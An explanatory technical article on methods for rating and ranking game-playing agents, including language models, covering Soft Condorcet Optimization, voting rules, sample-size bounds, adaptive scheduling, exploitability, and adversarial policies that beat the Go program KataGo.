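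Many researchers want a rating for each agent, as Elo provides, and many datasets lack results for most pairs. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) presents a rating method for this situation. It builds on the Kemeny-Young rule, which counts the pairs of agents that a ranking puts in the opposite order to each ballot and chooses the ranking with the smallest total. Any Condorcet winner comes first. But *m* agents have *m*! possible rankings, so checking them all is impractical for more than about ten agents.

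Soft Condorcet Optimization replaces the count with a smooth function of ratings. If *N*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ballots that rank *a* above *b*, and θₐ is agent *a*'s rating, it minimises

*L*(θ) = Σ *N*(*a*, *b*) / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different agents. Each term is close to zero if *a*'s rating is well above *b*'s and close to one if it is well below. The constant τ sets how sharply the function changes between the two. The ratings must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100.

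Soft Condorcet Optimization is closely related to Elo. Both pass the difference between two ratings through a logistic curve, and the result can be read as p̂, the predicted probability that *a* beats *b*. When *a* does beat *b*, the error is −log p̂ in Elo and 1 − p̂ in Soft Condorcet Optimization. If the predicted probability was 1 per cent, these errors are 4.6 and 0.99. Badly mispredicted results therefore have a large effect on Elo ratings, whereas Soft Condorcet Optimization counts any result as at most one mistake.

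Elo can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, even though such an agent beats every other agent by majority vote. Suppose two ballots rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B on all five ballots, so A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Elo therefore ranks A first.

Now consider C's comparisons with either rival, and let p̂ be the predicted probability that C wins. The total error for Soft Condorcet Optimization is

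3(1 − p̂) + 2p̂ = 3 − p̂,

which keeps falling as C's rating rises. For Elo, the total is −3 log p̂ − 2 log(1 − p̂), which is smallest at p̂ = 0.6 and then rises again. The same reasoning applies to any Condorcet winner, because it always has more votes for it than against it in every comparison. Lanctot and colleagues thus prove that the lowest possible error requires giving a Condorcet winner the highest permitted rating.

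The guarantee allows another agent to share the highest rating. Gradient descent may also miss the error function's lowest point, because the function can have several local minima. In tests on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of elections and other preference data, the method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92 per cent of the time in every size group up to 500 candidates, but only 56 per cent of the time with more than 500. On the 865 smaller sets for which the Kemeny-Young ranking could be computed, the method's ranking disagreed with it on an average of 0 to 4.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the number of candidates.

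The Fenchel-Young loss, a second error function tested in the same work, has only one minimum and is therefore easier to minimise. It does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, and in the five-ballot example it ranked A first, as Elo did.

Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks the Go programs, which have no Condorcet winner, in the same order as Ranked Pairs, as long as the allowed range of ratings is wide compared with τ.

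The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy played by 52,958 people. A payoff table for every combination of seven players would need more than 10³³ cells, and even a table of pairwise majorities would have about 2.8 billion entries, nearly all of them empty. The researchers fitted each method to 28,049 games and used it to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would put 10.5 pairs in the wrong order on average. Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong, its Fenchel-Young version 8.05, and both Elo and Copeland 8.34.

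The improvement over Elo is about one percentage point. It may be slightly smaller in practice, because 8.10 and 8.05 are the lowest errors on the test games at any point during fitting, and the errors later rose. Copeland beat Elo in a similar test in the 2023 paper, but not here. With an average of about four games per person, no ranking could predict the results very well.

### Voting across games and contexts

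Voting rules can also combine rankings produced by other methods. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search algorithms written by language models with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games. It ranks the algorithms on each game with α-Rank, treats each ranking as a ballot, and combines the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization. α-Rank handles any cycles within a game, and using ballots avoids comparing scores from different games.

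The new algorithms averaged a rating of 509.4 on 19 games that were not used to develop them, compared with 506.6 for the best established algorithm and 503.2 for PUCT, the search rule AlphaZero used. These gaps are hard to interpret because nearly all the ratings were between 490 and 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Li and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the logistic function, which hardly changes once two ratings are several τ apart, so gradient descent does little to separate them further. They therefore also report how often the new algorithms ranked above each competitor. On the same games, the new algorithms ranked above PUCT 62 per cent of the time and above the closest competitor 52 per cent of the time.

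The two-stage method also keeps some of α-Rank's weaknesses. Several of the established algorithms were variants of one another, and near-copies can change how α-Rank orders the algorithms within a game. At large values of α, an algorithm that beats all the others receives the entire score, so the ballot contains almost no information about the rest.

Gemp and colleagues define an equilibrium in which a vote picks each player's best response. Suppose an opponent plays rock 25 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 45 per cent. Against rock, a player ranks paper first, rock second and scissors last, and this ranking gets 25 per cent of the votes. The rankings against paper and scissors get 30 and 45 per cent. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, rock scores 1.15, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best response. In the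 researchers' Atari experiment, every agent received one of four grades in each game. Rainbow was the strongest agent even when an adversary chose the games, whereas Nash averaging had put it in a four-way tie.

The winner can also depend on who is voting. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of voters. In one group, one model beats both others, while the other group's votes form a cycle. The maximal lottery for all voters changes with the relative sizes of the groups. The paper proposes a lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible mixtures of groups.

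Ma and colleagues instead estimate a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, so that one model can win on mathematics and another on writing. Voters see only a few of the models' answers to any prompt, so the researchers first train a model to predict the missing comparisons. They then correct its predictions using its errors on the actual votes, giving more weight to comparisons that voters rarely see. Another model learns to predict the equilibrium directly from the prompt, which avoids solving a new game for each prompt.

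They tested this on ten language models with 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents in 256 settings, with votes drawn from three judges. The table shows the average majority, in percentage points, that the best rival choice of agent could win against each method's choice:

| | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium for each context** | 38.0 | 6.6 |
| **Bradley-Terry for each context** | 39.5 | 9.9 |
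| **One maximal lottery for all contexts** | 42.3 | 10.5 |

The robust lottery did no better than the ordinary one. Taking context into account clearly helped with the driving agents but helped only a little with language models, where a well-chosen rival could still win by a wide margin. In simulations with a single voter, whose preferences cannot form a cycle, the new method did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each context.

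### Lost margins and Arrow's theorem

Ballots remove the need for a common scale, but they also discard how much better one agent did than another. This loses nothing in Go, where a game has only a winner and a loser. In poker, the aim is to win money, and a player who wins most hands by taking small pots can still go broke by losing a few huge ones. Under voting by pairing, Grok 4 would also have lost its third place in the Game Arena poker tournament, which it owed largely to heavy wins over one weak opponent.

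Gemp and colleagues bound this loss. If a player's payoffs against each opposing choice are nonnegative and sum to one, some voting rules always choose a response whose expected payoff is within one half of the best available. In the worst case, these rules still fall short by at least one quarter. The loss is small when rankings and payoffs mostly agree.

A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 describes another cost of using only rankings. It concerns rules that turn any set of ballots into one overall ranking of three or more candidates. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

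- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on any other candidate.
- No single voter always determines the result.

Practical voting rules usually violate the second condition. Ranked Pairs, for example, places AlphaGo's value version above Zen when all three Go programs take part, but places Zen first if the policy version withdraws. Lanctot and colleagues note that maximal lotteries satisfy a version of this condition, which is possible because a lottery is not a ranking. If we rank the programs by their probabilities in the lottery, however, the same reversal occurs. The value version has probability 0.625 and Zen has 0.25 when all three take part, but Zen has probability 1 if the policy version withdraws.

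Averaging scores across tasks avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than rankings. The order of two agents then depends only on their own scores, provided that a point is worth the same on every task and the scale does not depend on who takes part. Where no such scale exists, evaluators have to choose a voting rule, and their choice can greatly change the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues ranked eight Atari agents with nine voting rules, and Rainbow came first under all of them. When they added a human and a random player, Rainbow remained the Condorcet winner, but the human came first by number of first places, third by approval voting (counting top-three places), sixth by Borda count and seventh by Copeland score. The human had the best score on 19 of the 54 games, but most of the agents beat the human on a majority of the games.

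## How many games a reliable ranking needs

When a ranking depends only on who beats whom, one misjudged pairing can change it completely. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 70 per cent of the time, and A beats C 51 per cent of the time. A beats both other agents, so in the limit of large α its α-Rank score is 1 and theirs are 0. If chance lowers A's measured win rate against C to 49 per cent, the three agents form a cycle and each scores one third. Their average win rates hardly change. A's falls from 60.5 to 59.5 per cent, C's rises from 39.5 to 40.5 per cent, and B's stays at 50 per cent.

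### Telling a small advantage from none

After *n* games between two nearly equal agents, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 0.98/√*n* on either side of the measured win rate. To separate a win rate of 51 per cent from 50, that distance has to shrink to 0.01, which takes (0.98/0.01)² or about 9,600 games. Even then, the measured rate will fall below 51 per cent about half of the time, and the interval will include 50. An 80 per cent chance of a clear result takes about twice as many games:

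| True win rate | Games for an interval that just reaches 50% | Games for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 24 | 49 |
| **60%** | 96 | 196 |
| **55%** | 384 | 785 |
| **52%** | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| **51%** | 9,600 | 19,600 |

A ranking may need only to identify the stronger of two agents, which is easier than measuring the win rate accurately. After 9,600 games, an agent with a true win rate of 51 per cent will appear weaker 2.5 per cent of the time. After 100 games, it will appear weaker 38 per cent of the time and tied 8 per cent of the time.

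These figures are for a single pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if every pair were this close and played 9,600 games, the chance of misjudging which agent is stronger in at least one pair would be 68 per cent.

### Sample bounds for α-Rank

Rowland and colleagues calculated how many games guarantee correct α-Rank scores in the limit of large α. Suppose that all payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, and that any two payoffs α-Rank has to compare differ by at least Δ. With *K* players and *S* combinations of agents, the scores are exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if every combination has more than

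(8*M*²/Δ²) log(2*SK*/δ)

independent games. The gap Δ matters most, since halving it quadruples the requirement. Going from three agents per player to ten raises the number of games per combination by only 37 per cent, although there are then 100 combinations instead of nine, and the smallest gap is likely to be narrower.

In the example with A, B and C, the smallest gap is 0.02 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 132,000 games for each of the nine combinations. This is far more than 9,600, partly because the guarantee covers every comparison at once and holds for any distribution of payoffs within the range. The formula also assumes separate simulated populations, so each arrow in the response graph depends on two separately estimated payoffs. With one simulated population, a single win rate determines each arrow, and the same kind of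 calculation gives about 20,500 games per pair.

The bound for finite α is of little practical use because it contains a sum that grows faster than exponentially with the number of combinations. For three agents per player, α = 0.1 and simulated populations of 50, the bound gives a figure of more than 10³⁶ games per combination to get every score within 0.01. In Rowland and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 games per combination gave reasonably accurate scores for tables from football and Kuhn poker. Larger values of α required more games.

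Their bound for Elo is also conservative. With ten agents, it requires about 38,000 games per pair to bring each agent's total predicted win rate within 0.1 of the value an error-free table would give. The proof does not account for errors in different pairings cancelling out. A normal approximation that accounts for this gives about 1,800 games per pair.

### Stopping when the arrows are clear

Nobody knows the smallest gap before playing, so Rowland and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that finds out as it goes, ResponseGraphUCB. It works as follows:

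1. List every pair of payoffs that α-Rank has to compare.
2. Play a game with one of the combinations on the list and update the confidence interval around its payoffs.
3. When the two intervals in a comparison no longer overlap, record the direction of the arrow and remove the comparison from the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

The intervals are wide enough to allow for repeated checking, so the whole graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of games again grows roughly with 1/Δ². If two payoffs are equal, their intervals may never separate and the algorithm may never stop, so Rowland and colleagues assume there are no ties.

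They tested it on random two-player games with no near-even results, on a football table with ten agents, and on three-player Kuhn poker with three agents per player. Intervals designed for win-or-lose results needed fewer games than general ones. In the random games, accepting a small overlap between intervals reduced the number needed roughly tenfold and produced few wrong arrows, but doing so gives up the guarantee.

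The football test shows a drawback of requiring high confidence. Ten agents per player create 900 comparisons, and the strict versions used all 100,000 games in their budget without settling every one. One method of choosing games kept sampling the same comparison until it was settled. At the strictest confidence levels, it used most of the budget on very few combinations and got many of the remaining arrows wrong. A looser setting spread the games more widely and made fewer errors overall.

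Knowing a game's structure can save more games than a clever schedule can. In a demonstration with two agents, the algorithm needed 244 games when it treated all four combinations separately, but 20 when it took into account that an agent averages a draw against a copy of itself and that each game counts for both seats.

### Playing only the matches that matter

ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine the direction of every arrow in the response graph, including arrows that cannot affect the scores. For example, if two agents lose to everyone else, α-Rank gives both a limiting score of zero, so the direction of the arrow between them doesn't matter. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) instead describes a method that chooses matches by their expected effect on the scores.

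The αIG algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. It draws many tables from this distribution and computes the α-Rank scores for each, which shows how uncertain the scores are. For each possible match, it then simulates some results, updates the distribution as if they had happened, and measures how much uncertainty would remain. It plays the match expected to leave the least uncertainty.

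In one test, two good agents always beat two bad ones, one good agent beat the other 55 per cent of the time, and the bad agents were exactly equal. Only the match between the good agents matters for the scores. αIG concentrated on that match, while ResponseGraphUCB also played many games between the bad agents, but αIG was only slightly more accurate for the same number of games. Its advantage was clear in a larger test with five bad agents and three good ones that formed a cycle. Rashid and colleagues show the savings as curves and give no overall percentage.

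The tests favour αIG somewhat, because the exact ties between bad agents break ResponseGraphUCB's assumptions. The tests are also artificial and have at most eight agents. The proof that the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero applies to a version of αIG that plans all its matches in advance, not to the practical version, which looks one step ahead.

The method also takes far more computation. Choosing one match in a game with a 4 × 4 table required 80,000 α-Rank calculations. Rashid and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when matches are slow, since a game of chess can take 40 minutes and a game of Dota 2 up to two hours. They also tried a rule that needs less computation, picking the match expected to move the distribution of scores furthest, and it did about as well. Both methods improved further when the researchers specified in advance that certain groups of entries were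 equal.

### Filling in pairs that never met

Another way to reduce the number of games is to leave some pairs unplayed and infer their results. This works if the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic patterns. An Elo table is an extreme case, since its log-odds have a rank of at most two, and A's results against B and B's against C are enough to predict A's against C.

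In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (2021), Du, Yan and colleagues play games between randomly selected pairs of agents, find a low-rank table that fits the results, and run α-Rank on the completed table. In theory, the number of entries needed grows in proportion to *nr* log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the table's rank, while a full table has *n*² entries.

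They tested the method on three synthetic games and twelve tables from the collection that Czarnecki and colleagues had studied. On selected tables from that collection, it needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer entries. Many of the tables do not strictly have low rank. The table for the 888 AlphaStar agents, for example, has rank 888, but Du and colleagues approximated it with one of rank 32.

These savings assume that every entry played is exact. Du and colleagues also prove a result for noisy entries, but the number of games it requires per pair includes the same enormous sum as the finite-α bound. The method is therefore better at reducing the number of pairs than the number of games per pair.

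A low-rank table can also miss an isolated upset. Suppose an agent resembles many weaker ones except that it beats the champion. If the two never meet, the completed table will probably predict that the agent loses to the champion. In the limit of large α, this single mistake could give the champion the whole score when other agents should share it.

### How uncertainty reaches the ratings

If some results are still uncertain when play stops, we can calculate the range of scores they allow. Rowland and colleagues do this for α-Rank by finding the directions of the uncertain arrows that give an agent its highest and lowest possible scores. An agent's score is one divided by the average time the process takes to return to that agent, so finding these limits becomes a shortest-path problem, which standard software can solve without trying every combination of arrows.

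Suppose that, among the three Go programs, only the result between Zen and AlphaGo's value version is in doubt. By this method, the value version's limiting score can then range from 1/3 to 1, and the other two programs' scores can each range from 0 to 1/3.

For Nash averaging, one can resample the games and solve the meta-game again each time. The table shows this for the five games that the value version and Zen probably played, of which the value version won two. The results of the other two pairings stay fixed.

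| Value's wins in five | Share of resamples | Nash weights (value, policy, Zen) | Value's limiting α-Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8% | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 0.33 |
| **1** | 26% | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 35% | 0.625, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **3 or more** | 32% | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The three programs tie at a Nash rating of zero in 68 per cent of the resamples. In the rest, the value version is alone at the top, the policy version's rating is −0.2, and Zen's is between −0.1 and −0.5. The value version's mean α-Rank score is 0.55, but no resample gives a score near that, so an average would be misleading here. Reporting how often each program comes first alone and how often it ties is more informative.

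Errors in the table also make the Nash team look better than it is. In the measured table, the team earns at least zero against every agent. In the true table, no team can guarantee more than zero, and a team chosen from noisy results may guarantee less.

Researchers have long considered the equilibrium when choosing which simulations to run. According to Rashid and colleagues, William Walsh and two colleagues proposed in 2003 sampling the payoffs that would most reduce the estimated error in the current Nash equilibrium.

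### Removing luck from each game

A tournament needs fewer games if luck affects each one less. Organizers can reduce luck by playing each deal twice with the seats swapped, as in the Game Arena poker tournament. Suppose two Kuhn poker players always check, so the higher card wins one chip. Each hand is then pure luck, but the two results from a duplicated deal cancel exactly.

If the two results from a duplicated deal each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The players swap cards the second time, so good cards help each player once, which tends to make ρ negative. At ρ = −0.5, duplicated deals give the same precision as twice as many independent hands.

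Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 10,000 duplicated deals for each of the 45 pairs of models, or 900,000 hands. The models played in episodes of 100 hands and could see every earlier hand in the episode, including the opponent's cards. The same deal could therefore lead to different play the second time, so duplication removed only part of the luck.

Data from the later Game Arena leaderboard suggest that the gain from mirroring can be modest. When Plomecka and colleagues took the mirrored episodes into account, the confidence intervals for differences between models narrowed by 10 per cent in poker and 12 per cent in a bargaining game. Without mirroring, the same precision would have required about 23 and 28 per cent more episodes, respectively. These figures are based on who won each episode, and the gain may be different for chips won.

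A control variate removes luck by calculation instead. It is a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the result, so subtracting its deviation from that average leaves a less variable result with the same mean. In the Kuhn poker example, a player's result is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1. A King is worth +1 on average, a Queen 0 and a Jack −1. After we subtract the value of the player's card, only hands with the Queen still vary, so the variance falls to one third and the same precision takes a third as many hands.

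AIVAT, a method that poker researchers use, applies such corrections throughout a hand. Whenever a card is dealt, it subtracts the difference between the estimated value of the new position and the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt. This difference averages zero even if the estimates are poor, so the corrections favour neither player, but better estimates remove more luck. AIVAT also corrects for a player's random choices, but only if their probabilities are known. If a language model returns only its chosen action, an organiser could still correct for the cards.

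### What bootstrap intervals leave out

Bootstrap intervals show how much ratings would vary if the same agents played the same schedule again with different luck. They are accurate only if the resampled units are independent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole episodes of Game Arena's poker because hands within an episode are not independent, as the models adapt to each other. A correlation of just 0.01 between results within a 100-hand episode would multiply the variance of the average by 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about two, compared with independent hands. The 20,000 hands played by each pair of models amount to 200 episodes, or 100 mirrored pairs of episodes.

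A perfect score causes a different problem for the bootstrap. If one agent won all five games against another, every resample would also show five wins, so the bootstrap would show no uncertainty. An exact 95 per cent interval for the win rate would run from 48 to 100 per cent. The bootstrap may therefore understate the uncertainty in the policy version's perfect score against Zen.

Bootstrap intervals also don't cover errors in the rating model. Plomecka and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals that average about 14 Elo points wide. They also simulated removing one model at a time and adding it back with an adaptive schedule. The three leading models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, because the simulated schedule gave them fewer games against much weaker opponents than the real schedule did. Replacing the simulated results with their expected values moved the final ratings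 by at most 2.5 points, so chance was not the main cause. When strengths differ between games, a single rating depends on the schedule, as it does when there are cycles.

The software that presents the game to a model and reads its moves can matter just as much. When Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with updated software, all eight models' ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 models they did not retest changed by at most 27 points.

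### Schedules that adapt to the results

The 61.7 per cent saving on Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard is relative to playing every scheduled pair up to a fixed limit. Their scheduler fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each game and refits it about every four minutes. If *d* is the fitted difference between two models and *V* its estimated variance, the confidence in their order is

*q* = Φ(|*d*|/√*V*),

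where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. A pair keeps its full target until *q* exceeds 0.95, and the target then falls to zero as *q* approaches 1. For a target of 100 episodes in each seating order, a confidence of 0.98 leaves 78 and a confidence of 0.99 leaves 48.

Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96 per cent of their limit, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16 per cent. The savings ranged from 50.5 per cent in bargaining to 72.7 per cent in Four in a Row, and the total cost fell from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. In two team games, the scheduler mistakenly counted each episode as four results, so it stopped too early, but the saving across the other eight games was still 61.9 per cent.

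The researchers checked the rankings against a complete chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. Using 1,462 of the recorded games, the scheduler ordered 1.1 per cent of the pairs differently from the full tournament, compared with 2.1 per cent when the same number of games was spread evenly. In simulations, the reduction in games grew from 62 per cent with ten models to 76 per cent with 50, and the rankings were slightly less accurate than those from playing every game.

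Those simulations gave each model a single strength, so there were no cycles. The scheduler relies on a similar assumption when it infers a pair's order from their results against others. In the simulated additions, nearly all pairs at least 400 points apart stopped after two episodes. If the supposed underdog in such a pair won 60 per cent of the time, it would lose both games 16 per cent of the time and split them 48 per cent. The real schedule averaged 6.9 episodes for such pairs, still too few to measure an upset well. The resulting data suit a Bradley-Terry leaderboard better than Nash averaging or α-Rank, whose rankings can depend on a single upset.

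*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) provides a general way to compare such schedules by measuring how far each method's ranking is from a known correct one. According to Plomecka and colleagues' summary of the results, Elo was a reliable baseline, but Soft Condorcet Optimization did better on real Atari data.

Plomecka and colleagues use the confidence *q* only to guide scheduling and do not treat it as a calibrated probability. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence level and stopping when it looks high enough produces too many false conclusions. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a test that is valid no matter when it stops.

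Their test, which compares two language models by people's preferences between their answers, works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler backs each model, starting with one unit of money. If a gambler expects their model to win a share ν of the judgments, each win multiplies their money by 2ν and each loss by 2(1 − ν). A gambler who backs the worse model has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The test therefore stops when either gambler reaches 20 units, and chooses that gambler's model.

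If the better model's true win rate is μ and the bets are set to match it, the average number of judgments is approximately

log(1/α) / [μ log 2μ + (1 − μ) log 2(1 − μ)],

where α is the permitted error rate, not α-Rank's parameter. With an error rate of 5 per cent, a win rate of 60 per cent takes about 150 judgments and one of 51 per cent about 15,000. The test is quick when the difference is large, but near-even pairs remain expensive.

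Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, then reweight the results so that the test still measures the original mix of prompts. In their example, one model wins 90 per cent of the time on one prompt and 60 per cent on another, equally common prompt. By their formula, knowing these rates exactly would reduce the average number of judgments needed from about 23 to 21. The saving is larger when prompts differ more, but poor predictions of people's preferences can cancel it out.

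The method ranks many models by running the test inside a sorting algorithm, which compares only some of the pairs. Merge sort, for example, can order ten models with at most 25 of the 45 possible comparisons. Across several datasets, the method used about 7 to 22 per cent of the full evaluation budget.

Sorting saves comparisons by assuming that the agents have a consistent order. If AlphaGo's value version beats the policy version and the policy version beats Zen, a sorting algorithm places the value version above Zen without comparing them. This is a mistake, because Zen beats the value version. The error guarantee for each comparison cannot reveal it, since both comparisons were correct. Only games between the value version and Zen would reveal the cycle.

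## What a fixed population of opponents cannot show

More games make a payoff table more accurate, but they give no information about opponents outside it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population contains only Rock and Scissors. Rock wins every game, so it has the better average and the higher Elo rating. Nash averaging gives it all the weight, its limiting α-Rank score is 1, and it wins under any of the voting rules. More games would not change this ranking, but adding Paper, which always beats Rock, would make all three tie. In a game like Go, researchers have to search for such an opponent to find out whether one exists.

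### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability takes in every opponent that the rules allow, not just those in the table. In a two-player zero-sum game, let π be the agent's policy and *u*(π′, π) the average payoff of an opponent who uses the policy π′. The opponent's best response is the policy that makes this payoff as large as possible. The agent's exploitability is

max *u*(π′, π) − *v*,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ and *v* is what the opponent would earn if both sides played optimally. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the agent guarantees itself the fair value of the game.

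NashConv applies the same idea to a whole set of policies, one for each player. It adds up what each player could gain by being the only one to change:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max *u*ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(π)].

It is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The meaning of "exploitability" varies between papers. *ApproxED* (2023), for example, uses it for the players' gains from unilaterally changing strategy.

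Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate both by hand. Take an agent that never bluffs, so it bets and calls only with the King. If it sits second, the first player's best response is:

| First player's card | Best choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | Bet, as a bluff | −0.5 |
| **Queen** | Check, then fold to a bet | 0 |
| **King** | Bet or check | +1 |

With the Jack, for instance, the opponent wins one chip when the agent folds a Queen and loses two when the agent calls with a King. The results for the three cards average 0.167 chips per hand. The first player would lose 0.056 if both players played optimally, so the agent's exploitability in the second seat is 0.222. The same calculation with the agent in the first seat gives 0.278. The NashConv of two such agents playing each other is therefore 0.5 chips, and one agent's exploitability averages 0.25 over the two seats.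 But two agents that never bluff break even against each other, so a tournament among them would not reveal this weakness.

A computer finds a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At each information set, it weights each possible hidden card by how likely the agent's policy was to reach that point with it, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. For example, a first player who has checked with the Queen and now faces a bet should fold, because this agent bets only with the King. The calculation has to cover the whole game tree, so an exact answer is infeasible for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions.

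In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead use search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat one particular agent. In small games, their estimates converged to the exact values. In larger games, the trained opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent. These estimates are lower bounds on the agent's exploitability. If the trained opponent wins, the agent has a weakness, but if it fails, a better opponent might still succeed.

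An agent can have low exploitability and still not win much. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, but on average it wins only as often as it loses against someone who always plays rock. To do better against a predictable opponent, an agent usually has to become somewhat predictable. Always playing paper would win every round against the rock player but lose every round to someone who always plays scissors.

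Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent can do badly even when it plays its part of a strategy profile with a NashConv of zero, because its opponent may be following a different equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers crash if each follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

### A Go program that loses to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

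The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost the next 1,000 games.

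They repeated the training against this protected version and got a different kind of adversary, now known as the cyclic adversary. It induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An unprotected KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. If each side plays Black equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 in win-rate terms, where the maximum is 0.5. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour.

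The adversary is nevertheless a weak Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. A tournament of ordinary strong programs would have shown no such cycle. Wang and colleagues see a conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among the strongest agents. But the adversary and the amateurs are far from the top, and the theoretical part of the hypothesis covers only perfect play. The result shows instead that a program can be far stronger than any human and still far from perfect.

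Other programs share the weakness, and humans can exploit it too. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time when playing it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

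### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained or fine-tuned new adversaries against each. The table shows how often adversaries using cyclic attacks won in the two sets of tests, along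 with one result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, for the December 2023 network with more search:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022** | 4,096 | 97% |
| **KataGo, May 2023** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **KataGo, May 2023** | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 65,536 | 27% |
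| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they do not rank the programs by robustness. KataGo did not necessarily get worse between May and December 2023, since the later adversary had also trained for longer. Comparing agents by approximate exploitability requires giving every attack a similar budget.

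The protection from the nine-round defence carried over poorly to new attacks. With enough search, the final version beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's compute. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. To a human, the new rings look only slightly different from the old ones and are no harder to handle.

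KataGo has another weakness besides rings. Another adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo needed to capture one stone in return but could not, because a rule forbade repeating an earlier position. This attack was less effective against deeper search than the ring attacks were.

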